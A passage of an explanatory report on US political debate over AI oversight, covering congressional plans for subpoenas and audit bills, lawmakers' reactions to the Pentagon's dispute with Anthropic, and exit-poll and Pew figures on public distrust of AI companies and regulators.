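Democrats won the House in November, and some want to use their new majority to compel answers. Miller and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey said Congress will print so many subpoenas that technology executives would have to plant new forests. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, is more conciliatory. He wants Obernolte's bills passed, and he told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

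Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, is a Republican and a computer engineer. He is friendlier to the industry than most of its critics, but he still wants licensed outsiders to check what the largest companies say. Other Republicans distrust the companies for different reasons. Roy does not want the federal government to stop states from restraining them, and the White House has at times suspected the safety-minded labs of exaggerating the danger.

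The most trusting remark from a lawmaker of either party came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not seeking re-election, said that when a company turns down business because it fears the consequences, "you should listen to them". He was judging Anthropic by the business it was willing to give up. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also criticised the Pentagon's treatment of the company, but concluded that Congress needed to pass strong, binding rules for military AI.

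Voters are more pessimistic about AI. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds said it will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In another exit-poll question reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These questions measure fear of the technology, not how many people would believe a particular lab's safety report, and many respondents were probably thinking about jobs or electricity bills.

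The Pew Research Center asked something closer to that in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew collected those answers before the hacking incidents, the export controls and the election, so opinions may have changed since. The results suggest that a company cannot win over the public simply by pointing to a government's approval, because most people doubted the government too.
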